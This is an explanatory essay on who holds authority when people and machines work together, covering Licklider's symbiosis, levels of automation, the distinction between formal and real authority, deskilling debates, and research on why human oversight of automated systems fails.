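# Who is in charge when people and machines work together: human authority at work and how it could pass to machines

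## What it means for people to be the senior partner

Workplace automation is the use of machines and software, from greenhouse thermostats to AI systems that write code, to do work that people would otherwise do. In most workplaces that use it, people still decide what the work is for, divide it into jobs, have the last word on the choices that matter, and can switch the machine off. Whoever holds these powers in a human–machine pair is the senior partner. A machine would be the senior partner if it set a worker's goals, handed out the tasks, settled the disputed cases and could send the worker home.

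### Four powers in one warehouse

People are the senior partner when they have four powers. They can set the goal, which is the result the work should produce. They can define the tasks by choosing what there is to do, who or what does each part, and what counts as finished. They can take the final decision in a particular case without needing anyone else's agreement. They can also stop the machine in time to make a difference.

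Consider an invented warehouse that sells plumbing parts and reorders its stock by software. The program tracks how many valves sit on the shelves or are on their way, and when the total falls to a threshold, the reorder point, it prepares an order. A common rule for the threshold is:

reorder point = expected sales while waiting for delivery + safety stock

If the warehouse sells 40 valves a day and the supplier takes five days, expected sales during the wait are 200. Sales vary, so the rule adds a reserve. Suppose five-day sales are normally distributed around 200 with a standard deviation of 30. A reserve of 60 then leaves roughly a 2 per cent chance of running out before the delivery arrives, and the program reorders when stock falls to 260.

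The owner set the goal by choosing the 2 per cent figure. A lower figure would mean fewer disappointed plumbers but more money tied up in stock, and that trade-off can't be settled by calculation alone. The operations manager defined the tasks: the software orders from approved suppliers, the staff count the stock on Fridays, and any order above £5,000 goes to a purchasing clerk. The software vendor also defined part of the work, because some of the settings are its defaults, which nobody has ever changed. The software makes the final decision on small orders, and the clerk on large ones. The shift supervisor can suspend all ordering from a screen on the loading dock.

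These powers can move separately. Suppose the vendor updates the program so that it chooses the acceptable chance of running out of each item to maximise profit. The owner then sets only the broader goal, profit, and no longer sets the 2 per cent limit that serves it. Saying that people "set the goal" therefore means little without specifying which goal. An owner who asks only for profit keeps much less power than one who sets each threshold.

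The power to stop the machine has a similar weakness, because its usefulness depends on what people can do afterwards. If nobody in the warehouse remembers how to order valves by hand, the shelves will be empty about a week after the software is suspended. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, required automated systems to allow manual control when a component of the automation fails. A note to the rule adds that taking back control should not depend on manual skills that the automation may have eroded.

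### Licklider's partnership

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made an early and influential proposal for dividing these powers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. He distinguished this partnership from existing systems. In the older ones, the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. Licklider observed that in some newer ones, such as large computer-centred control systems, people were there "more to help than to be helped", because engineers had set out to automate everything and had left people the functions they could not automate.

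In the partnership he hoped for, people would set the goals and supply the motivation. They would formulate the hypotheses, ask the questions, define the criteria and judge the computer's output. They would also handle very improbable situations, which in his view was already one of the operator's most important functions, since many small probabilities can add up to a large one. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. Where the statistics allowed, it would also make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action. It would do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

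Licklider's division of work leaves people in charge of the goal, much of the task definition and the final decision. He said little about stopping the machine, perhaps because the programs of his day stopped by themselves when they reached a case the programmer had not foreseen, and could not continue until someone extended the program.

Licklider admitted that his evidence was slight. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements of speech intelligibility into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. One researcher's record cannot show how people in technical work generally divide their time. But Licklider also noticed, with some embarrassment, that his choice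 of what to attempt depended heavily on whether the clerical work was feasible, even though he was free to set any goal he liked.

Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be 10 or 500, a range too wide to rule out much. He conceded that the partnership would probably end, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. The concession was also about ability. He thought it quite possible that machines would outdo the human brain at most of its functions, but he left open whether a more able machine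 would also choose the goals.

He did identify one way control could shift. Instructions to computers, he wrote, specify the steps to take, while instructions to people specify goals, and he expected that computers would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. Giving a machine a goal lets it define part of the task. For example, an owner who used to tell the software to order 200 valves when the count reached 260 might now tell it to keep valves in stock, which leaves the software to choose when to order and how many.

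### Levels and stages of automation

Licklider set out his division of labour as a list in prose, but engineers who had to design particular systems wanted something closer to a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gave them one with ten levels. The scale was developed for the remote control of undersea vehicles, but it became a standard reference far outside that field. The table below paraphrases it as *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later restated it, with the warehouse as illustration.

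| Level | What the computer does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The clerk counts valves and writes the order |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A screen lists every supplier and pack size |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three cheapest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes a single order |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when the clerk clicks |
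| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The order goes out and the clerk gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look the order up in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The clerk hears only of orders that the program classes as unusual |
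| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Orders go out and the clerk has no part in them |

The levels are unevenly spaced. Up to level 4, the person still makes the choice. At level 5 the machine needs the person's consent, and at level 6 it treats silence as consent, which is a large difference in a busy office. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the warehouse, scanners acquire the stock counts, a forecasting program analyses them, a person or a program chooses the quantity and the supplier, and the order goes out. One firm might fully automate the scanning and forecasting but leave the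 clerk to choose the order and place it by telephone. Another might have the clerk count the stock by hand and type in the figures, then let the software choose and send the order. Averaging over the stages could give both firms the same level of automation, even though the clerk makes the final decision only in the first.

Even the four-stage version measures how automated a task is, not who is in charge of it. An undersea arm, for example, might have a stored routine for taking a nut off a bolt. It grips, turns and pulls, and if the pull meets resistance it turns again. Once started, the arm needs no help, so the task sits near the top of the scale. But a person chose the nut, wrote the routine, decided how much resistance means that the nut is still attached, and can press a stop button. That person holds three of the four powers outright and has delegated the fourth within narrow limits.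 In a warehouse, by contrast, a program might choose the shelf for each box and set the order and pace of the work, while a worker carries every box by hand. None of the physical work is automated, but the worker is the junior partner throughout.

The scale starts from a task that somebody has already defined, so it has no level for setting the goal or defining the task. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Whoever makes that decision, usually a designer or an employer, has authority over both the operator and the machine but is not on the scale.

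*Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter of the National Research Council's survey of research needs in human factors, reported that automation over the previous fifteen years had created more and more jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator in such a job is responsible for the whole system, even though the machine does nearly all of the work.

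### The right to decide and control over the decision

Two terms from economics help to describe that operator's position. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which may come from ownership, contract, rank or law. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws this distinction for organisations made up of people. It notes that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. A superior can overrule a subordinate but often refrains because the subordinate knows more. Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model builds on that difference in information.

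Suppose that after one bad purchase the warehouse owner abolishes the £5,000 limit, so the clerk must now approve every order. Small orders drop from level 7 to level 5, and on paper the warehouse has become less automated. But the software proposes 400 orders a day, and checking each for thirty seconds would take three hours and twenty minutes. The clerk has other work and soon approves orders a page at a time. The clerk has gained formal authority over small orders, but the software still has real authority over what the warehouse buys.

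A clerk who approves a long run of orders may still be in control. A clerk who checks a sample, finds it sensible and lets the rest through may be using limited time well. The better test is whether the clerk could recognise a bad order and whether refusing it would change what arrives at the loading dock, neither of which can be determined from a log of approvals.

Formal authority usually passes through a recognised act that leaves a record, such as a new contract or a change in company rules. Real authority, however, can shift gradually without anyone deciding it should. A reversal, in which authority over work passes from people to machines, could therefore be well advanced in a firm whose organisation chart still shows a person in charge of every decision.

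These terms need some care when applied to software. The subordinates Aghion and Tirole described have interests of their own, such as perks, career prospects and an easier job. A reordering program has no interests of its own, but the people who sell it or choose its objective do, and its recommendations may favor those interests.

### Which human decides

People as a group can keep all four powers while a particular person loses every one she had. For example, a stock clerk with twenty years in the building might judge by eye how many valves to order. Head office then buys software to do this, chooses its settings and keeps the right to switch it off, and the clerk now scans boxes. Humans still control at least the goal, the tasks and the stop button, but that control has moved from a worker to managers or owners.

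The clerk may never have had much formal authority to lose. Aghion and Tirole quote a definition by Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, within some "area of acceptance". A worker employed on those terms has handed many choices to another human before any machine arrives. But the clerk did have real authority, because nobody at head office knew enough about valves to overrule her. Software that records every sale gives head office that knowledge, and she loses her control. The FAA standard also lists "a redistribution of authority for tasks" among the effects that new automation may have on its users.

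Licklider had seen the same division in 1960. He wrote that every man-made system is meant to help someone, but that person may be outside the system, while the operator inside it mostly helps the machine. He also doubted that a company president would want to work with a computer except as a hobby. He thought business moved slowly enough for briefings, so specialists would use the computer and report to the president. Under that arrangement, the president keeps the right to decide, but most of the information is with the specialists.

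Workers can therefore lose control first and managers later. When head office takes ordering away from the clerk and gives it to software that managers understand and adjust, authority has passed from one human to another. If the people who chose the settings then leave, and their successors accept whatever the software recommends because they cannot judge it, real authority has passed to the machine. The clerk, still scanning boxes, might not notice this second change.

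## How industrial automation left job design with people

Most industrial machines repeated fixed steps that somebody had built or programmed into them, and they stopped or spoiled the work when conditions changed. People therefore had to write the procedure, fit the surrounding work to it and handle whatever it did not cover. Whoever did this was defining the tasks, one of the senior partner's four powers.

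The Jacquard loom of 1801 is an early example of industrial automation. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls it arguably the first digital computer. Holes in a chain of punched cards told the loom which threads to lift, and one surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. The loom could repeat the portrait as long as it had silk, but people had to choose the subject, punch the cards and mend broken threads.

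They also had to arrange the workplace to suit the machine. A machine can move a windscreen into place on an assembly line because the line brings every car body to the same spot. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A firm that bought an inflexible machine had to control its environment by deciding where parts would arrive, who would load them and who would check the result.

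Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, observed that automation sometimes eliminated particular jobs but more often shrank several of them, leaving "fractional remainders" that an employer could combine into new ones. Suppose automatic machines take over metal cutting from three machinists, who still load the metal, measure the parts and clear jams. Their manager can give all the loading to one person and all the measuring to another, or put one skilled worker in charge of all three machines. The machines will run under either arrangement, so someone has to decide how to divide the work.

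### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor and colleagues turned this limit on machines into an economic model. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why some tasks don't qualify. Driving through city traffic is routine to most commuters, but in 2003 they classed it as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules well enough for a computer to follow them.

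| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Moving a windscreen into place; machines replace labour | Driving in city traffic; computers have little effect either way |
| Information work | A bookkeeper's calculations; computers replace labour | Solving a new problem or managing people; computers make labour more productive |

In the model, a firm's output Q depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour N:

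Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

R and C are added because, in the model, people and computers are perfect substitutes in routine tasks. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and the wage for routine work falls because no firm will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Nonroutine labour becomes more valuable, since one more unit of it adds β × ((R + C)/N)^(1 − β) to output, which grows with C. If β is one half, quadrupling routine input doubles the output from an extra unit of nonroutine labour.

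To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined the US government's descriptions of each occupation with census and survey data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine labour declined from the 1970s onwards and nonroutine analytic and interactive work increased, mostly in industries that were computerising quickly. These shifts appeared at every level of education. They were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, which makes a general drift towards brainwork a less likely explanation. The model could account for 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

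These data can't isolate the effect of computers as an experiment could. They also describe the tasks people do, which only partly show who is in charge. Coordinating and managing other people is nonroutine, so rule-following machines couldn't do some of the senior partner's work. But people can also do nonroutine work without being in charge, as a lorry driver does in city traffic when a dispatcher decides every stop.

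### Taylor's planning department

Factories had rules for workers long before they had computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, wanted to move as much of the thinking as possible from the workshop to a planning department. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he proposed that managers collect workers' unwritten knowledge, reduce it to rules, and give each worker written instructions for tasks planned at least a day ahead.

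Taylor's own trade of metal cutting shows how this worked. A machinist had to decide how fast to run the machine and how fast to feed the tool through the metal. By his own account, Taylor spent 26 years on experiments to find the right settings, which depended on twelve variables such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. His colleagues then built slide rules that combined the variables, so a planner could work out the speed and feed and send them to the machinist on a card.

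The decision had passed from the machinist to the planner, much as ordering passed from the stock clerk to head office, and the machine tool had no more control than before. Taylor wanted this result because he believed that workers deliberately worked slowly, and that managers could not prevent it while only the workers knew how long a job should take. His book is better evidence of what he intended than of what most factories did, and historians have disputed some of his success stories.

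### Record-playback and numerical control

After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to make a machine tool follow instructions by itself. The methods differed in where the instructions came from.

General Electric developed record-playback at Schenectady, New York, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the recording made the machine cut another part the same way. If the machinist heard the tool begin to chatter and slowed the feed, the recording kept that adjustment. The machinist's skill went directly into the program, including skill he could not have put into words.

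Numerical control began with the drawing of the part. A programmer described the shape mathematically and calculated a path for the centre of the cutting tool. If a cutter 20 millimetres across trims a plate to 100 by 60 millimetres, for example, its centre must stay 10 millimetres outside every edge, so it follows a rectangle of 120 by 80. A curved aircraft part could need a very large number of calculated points. The programmer then added speeds and feeds and put everything on punched tape. A control unit read the tape, drove the motors and corrected their position as they moved. The machinist was not needed until the tape reached the machine, when somebody had to load the metal, watch the cut and stop it if it went wrong.

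The historian David Noble compared the two methods in an early essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design*, and then in *Forces of Production* (1984). The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early systems performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Their designers did not know how much unwritten skill machinists contributed, so they had assumed that programming would be trivial.

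Noble argued that managers and their military customers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists and gave it to the programming office. With record-playback, machinists would have created the programs themselves. His essay also examined how an expensive system favoured large contractors over small workshops. He thought that how a factory used the machines depended on struggles between workers and managers on the shop floor, and not only on the design.

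Numerical control also had technical advantages. A mathematical program could describe curves that even a good machinist would struggle to cut by hand, and a programmer could change it without making a new part. Noble himself lists early technical shortcomings among the reasons record-playback failed. Managers would have bought the same system whether they wanted precise aircraft parts or obedient machinists, so it is difficult to tell how much the wish for control mattered.

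The British experience partly supports Noble's argument about the role of military money. In a thesis on Britain's early control technology, Hamilton (1997) found that British firms began four projects in the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. This suggests commercial demand was weak at first, though Britain and the United States differed in many ways besides military spending.

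### Who wrote the programs

*Forces of Production* had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. One dispute was about whether aerospace, where Noble had found programming separated from cutting, was typical. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die systems company, discussed this with James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner wrote that the big aerospace bureaucracies had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed numerical-control machines and that most belonged to job shops, small firms that make parts to order. There, he wrote, the worker's role had changed "from bee to architect". His figure was an estimate rather than a survey result, and he had a business interest in the technology. Fallows admired the book's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably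 deskills workers.

Maryellen Kelley's article *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) compared many workplaces, some of which let blue-collar workers program their machines and some of which did not. Similar equipment was compatible with either division of labour, which is evidence against a strong version of the deskilling argument. German firms were more likely to combine the jobs of programmer and machine operator, which American firms typically kept separate.

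Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming and each worker looked after more machines. Unionised plants were also significantly more efficient than non-union ones. These findings compare different plants, so well-run plants may just have trusted their workers more. But if the association is even partly causal, managers who kept programming in a separate office were losing some output. That would fit Noble's suspicion that managers valued control for its own sake, and would also mean that competition put some pressure on them to give up that control.

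A person wrote the program in all these workplaces. Noble and his critics disagree about who that person was, and the answer varied with the size of the firm, the country and the bargaining strength of the workforce.

### Skill as mechanisation rises

Harry Braverman had already extended the argument from machine tools to work in general. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), subtitled *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*, starts from a contradiction in writing about modern jobs. Writers maintained both that automation required ever more education and mental effort and that work had broken up into petty operations that demanded less skill and bored workers. Braverman explained this contradiction by arguing that employers systematically separate the conception of work from its execution. A small group plans, and everyone else carries out the plan at lower wages and with less power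 to object. Machinery let employers build into equipment the control that Taylor had sought through instruction cards.

Braverman drew on plant studies by James Bright of Harvard Business School. For *Automation and Management* (1958), Bright visited thirteen highly automated production facilities. He ranked machinery on seventeen levels, from work by hand through power tools to machines that measure and correct their own output and, at the top, predict the correction needed. He then judged what each level required of the operator, including skill, effort, education and decision-making.

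The skill required rose over the lowest levels, where a person still guided a powered tool by hand. It then tended to fall as the machine took over the guiding and later the measuring and correcting. Many managers had expected automation to require a more skilled workforce throughout, but Bright found that it often did not require more skilled operators. This complicated pay. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques* (1963), quoted Bright's warning that a fair assessment would often find that "this automated job is worth less than the former job".

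Bright's curve summarises his judgements about advanced plants in the 1950s, and it covers only operators, not the people who designed, programmed and repaired the equipment. Some of the skill that left the operator's job may have moved to those people. Braverman would have accepted this, since he thought that planning became concentrated among fewer people. An operator who mostly watches may also lose the skill needed to step in.

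The evidence on later technology is less gloomy. A committee on new manufacturing technology, in a report from the National Academies Press, found that workers needed broader skills and that the number of job classifications had fallen at nearly every existing site that introduced the technology. Autor and colleagues measured an increase in nonroutine work at all levels of education, which also counts against a general decline in skill. But neither finding refutes Braverman on power, because a worker can have a broader job and still have no say in what it consists of.

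### Information, communication and the place of decisions

Surveys of firms can measure that say directly. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) separates two effects of computers that earlier studies had lumped together. Easier access to information lets people lower down solve more problems themselves, so nurses can now diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. But people higher up can also decide more from a distance when communication is easier. Ambassadors once decided on war and peace because no message could reach home in time, and now they take instructions.

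Their model treats each decision as a problem that someone needs knowledge to solve. Problems run from common to rare, and a worker learns to handle a share z of the range, starting with the common ones, and refers the rest to a manager. The firm does best when learning one more problem costs as much as asking about it:

a = h × f(z) × M

Here a is the cost of learning, h is the manager's time per question, f(z) is how often the next problem comes up, and M is the cost of a manager's time. Suppose that frequency falls in a straight line to zero for the rarest problem, so that f(z) = 2(1 − z), and that a is 0.2, h is 0.25 and M is 2. Workers then learn 80 per cent of the range of problems and refer 4 per cent of problems to managers. If a question takes half as much of the manager's time, they learn only 60 per cent and refer 16 per cent. If instead learning costs half as much, they learn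 90 per cent and refer 1 per cent.

To test these predictions, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews from 2006 with plant managers in about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They matched the interviews with separate data on the firms' software. They treated enterprise resource planning systems, which combine a company's records on orders, stocks, staff and finance, as a sign of easy access to information at the managerial level. They treated computer-aided design and manufacturing software as a sign of easy access to information on the factory floor, and internal data networks as a sign of easy communication.

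Plant managers had more freedom from headquarters over investment, hiring, new products and marketing in firms with enterprise resource planning, and less in firms with internal networks. Workers with design and manufacturing software had more say over the pace of work and the allocation of tasks. Internal networks appeared to reduce workers' say too, but that result was not statistically significant.

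The effects are modest. A rise of about 20 percentage points in the share of firms with enterprise resource planning was associated with an increase of 0.038 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy, and a similar rise in internal networks was associated with a fall of 0.040. The paper describes these effects as substantial because an equivalent change would take a 38 per cent rise or fall in the proportion of graduates, but few plant managers would notice such a shift.

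Firms that like to delegate might also choose different software, so the analysis required a cause of adoption unrelated to that preference. It used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest seller of these planning systems, has its headquarters. A firm twice as far away was about 24 per cent less likely to have such a system, and the analysis again linked the software to more autonomy. The estimated effect was far larger than in the ordinary comparison but imprecise, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

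Workers in the survey had little authority to begin with. Their plant managers reported that workers mostly set the pace of work in 11 per cent of cases and mostly decided who did which task in 12 per cent. Better software shifted some decisions between levels of the same hierarchy, but most decisions about job design stayed with management.

### Robots and the number of managers

*The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) found in Canadian data that managers lost ground when firms adopted industrial robots, though manual workers might have seemed more at risk. An earlier version, Dixon's *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (2020), details the evidence. Canada makes few robots, so customs records of imports show which firms bought them. Dixon linked these records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to a workplace survey covering 3,981 establishments from 2001 to 2006.

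Total employment rose at firms that invested in robots, but the number of managers fell. In a comparison of similar firms, doubling robot capital was associated with roughly 1 per cent more employees and about 5 per cent fewer managers. The drop was larger in the raw figures. By 2006, workplaces that adopted robots had 53 per cent as many managers as in 2001, compared with 95 per cent at other workplaces. The remaining managers supervised more people. Employment of middle-skilled workers also fell, while employment of low-skilled and high-skilled workers rose.

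Dixon's explanation is that robots make fewer errors and do not slack, so a firm needs less supervision to keep quality steady. Firms that bought robots placed more importance on improving quality, but no more on cutting labour costs, which makes it less likely that they decided to cut managers before they bought robots. Firms may still buy robots because they are growing, so the rise in employment in particular may not be due to the robots.

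Authority over training passed from managers to non-managerial employees, while authority over the choice of production technology passed from managers to owners or corporate headquarters. A doubling of robot capital went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance that employees made training decisions, and the shift in technology decisions was of a similar size.

This result comes from a survey question in which respondents chose who normally made each decision from five options: non-managerial employees, supervisors, senior managers, people outside the workplace such as headquarters, and the owners. The options did not include machines. This was reasonable for the industrial robots of the early 2000s, which did not make decisions such as which equipment to buy. But it means that studies of this kind can detect authority moving between people but not to software.

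### Why people kept the power to define tasks

Job design stayed with people partly because machines could not write their own procedures. Someone had to understand the work well enough to punch the cards or calculate the path of the cutter, and that person could usually predict what the machine would do and change it. People were also needed to deal with broken threads and to arrange the factory so that threads rarely broke. All of this depended on machines following explicit rules. Autor and colleagues described the need for explicit instructions as a binding constraint "at present", and noted that pattern-recognition software was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Two of their examples of tasks that programmers could not yet automate were driving in city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, and machines now do both.

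People also kept control of job design for reasons unrelated to rules. Owners had the right to decide because they owned the factory. Berger (2020), in an MIT research brief on manufacturing, still expected individual company owners to make the decisions about automation. If Noble is right, managers had their own reasons to keep control and were prepared to pay for it. Workers and unions could sometimes bargain for a share of that control. Making machines more capable does not remove these interests or determine whether a factory should aim for higher profits, safer work or better parts.

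The two sets of causes supported different kinds of authority. Ownership and contract gave people the formal right to design jobs. Their real authority also depended on a planner or machinist having worked out the procedure and knowing what was in it. If a machine can learn a procedure from examples, or find its own steps towards a goal, the owner keeps the formal right, but there may be nobody at the workplace who knows how the work is done.

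## How well people watch automated systems

When a machine takes over a job, the employer usually keeps someone for oversight, which means watching the system, checking its work and correcting it where needed. Two of the senior partner's powers, overruling the machine and stopping it in time, depend on oversight because a person must first notice the fault. People are often poor at oversight, in large part because of how automation changes their jobs.

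### The tasks left over

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about process industries such as power generation. Like Licklider, she saw that designers automated what they could and left people the rest, partly because they thought operators were unreliable. People get these leftover tasks whether or not they do them well or the tasks together make a sensible job. The tasks are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

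Taking over from a machine requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator who needs to move a plant to a new temperature makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the temperature settles quickly. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sends it swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do this work may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

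People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they retain little from a classroom if they never apply it. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

Monitoring is also difficult because the operator has to check a computer that the firm installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, like the warehouse clerk with 400 orders to approve.

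Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the plant could shut itself down. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice at work. She gave no figure for how much skill a given amount of practice preserves, and she pointed out that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her idea to her own field, arguing that its main remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also make a problem worse.

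She bases her paper's argument on other people's research and adds few measurements of her own. She describes several ways oversight can fail, which researchers have tested separately.

### Attention

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied attention in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular jumps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour.

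Bainbridge concluded from research of this kind that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double jumps. But a plant operator may wait months for a fault, and missing even one can be serious. She wanted alarms to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

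People watch a machine less well when it is reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. People whose system stayed equally reliable throughout missed far more of these faults than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People monitored the engine well when that was their only task, which suggests that those with other tasks had sensibly moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it. But the sessions were short and the faults frequent, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a professional would miss a fault that occurs once a year.

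### Keeping track of the situation

An operator can notice an alarm at once and still not know what to do. People who control a process by hand keep a current mental picture of it, including what is about to happen and what they plan to do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over from a machine in ten seconds doesn't have time to do that.

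Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated driving task in which people chose routes with different amounts of help from a computer adviser. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on full automation were slower to take over the decision. They knew the facts about as well as the others did but understood less of what those facts meant. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments on the degree of automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action, the third of the four stages in Parasuraman's earlier model.

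Aviation seems to contradict this, because flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it. Engines, air traffic control and crew training also improved, so automation was not the only cause, but it probably helped. Bainbridge herself cited experiments in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another study she cited, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think.

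A better safety record is also compatible with worse pilots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hand-flown aircraft crash once in 100,000 flights. Automated aircraft need a pilot to rescue them equally often, and pilots who are out of practice fail at one rescue in five:

crashes per flight = chance that the automation needs rescuing × chance that the pilot fails

The automated fleet then crashes once in 500,000 flights, so passengers are five times safer. If regular practice cut failed rescues to one in fifty, the fleet would crash once in five million flights. Automation and practice would both be worth paying for, but the total number of crashes would not measure how well the pilots could take control.

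### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect people who are alert and have seen that evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it were more likely to miss that problem than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's incorrect recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them. The participants were not pilots and no lives were at risk, so the error rates may not carry over to a real cockpit.

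Following a reliable machine is not in itself a bias. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and a gauge 99 per cent of the time, each gives a yes-or-no reading, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

chance that the aid is the wrong one = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

A person who sees only the aid should usually follow it. If they can also see the gauge and the two disagree, they should go with the gauge, and will be right about five times in six. Avoiding the mistake of sticking with the aid takes effort, because the person has to look at the gauge.

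### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled how a person decides whether that effort is worthwhile, and then tested the idea on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter must accept or reject a candidate. The AI gives a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good candidates, and a number a, which is at least 1, measures how precise the AI is. If half of all candidates are good, a recruiter who sees the score should believe that

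P(good) = s^(a − 1) / (s^(a − 1) + (1 − s)^(a − 1))

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can either rely on the score without effort or spend effort C to find out the truth. Checking is worthwhile when P(good) is between C and 1 − C, because the score then leaves enough doubt.

If C is 0.2, an AI with a = 1.5 would be right about 65 per cent of the time on its own. The recruiter checks 90 per cent of candidates, and the pair get 1.4 per cent of decisions wrong. If a rises to 2, the AI alone would be right 75 per cent of the time, but the recruiter checks only 60 per cent of candidates, so the pair make more mistakes with the better AI and their error rate rises to 4 per cent. The recruiter has still chosen sensibly, because the average payoff after subtracting the effort of checking rises from about 0.81 to 0.84. The firm suffers from the extra mistakes but does not experience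 the saved effort, so it may see the recruiter as merely careless.

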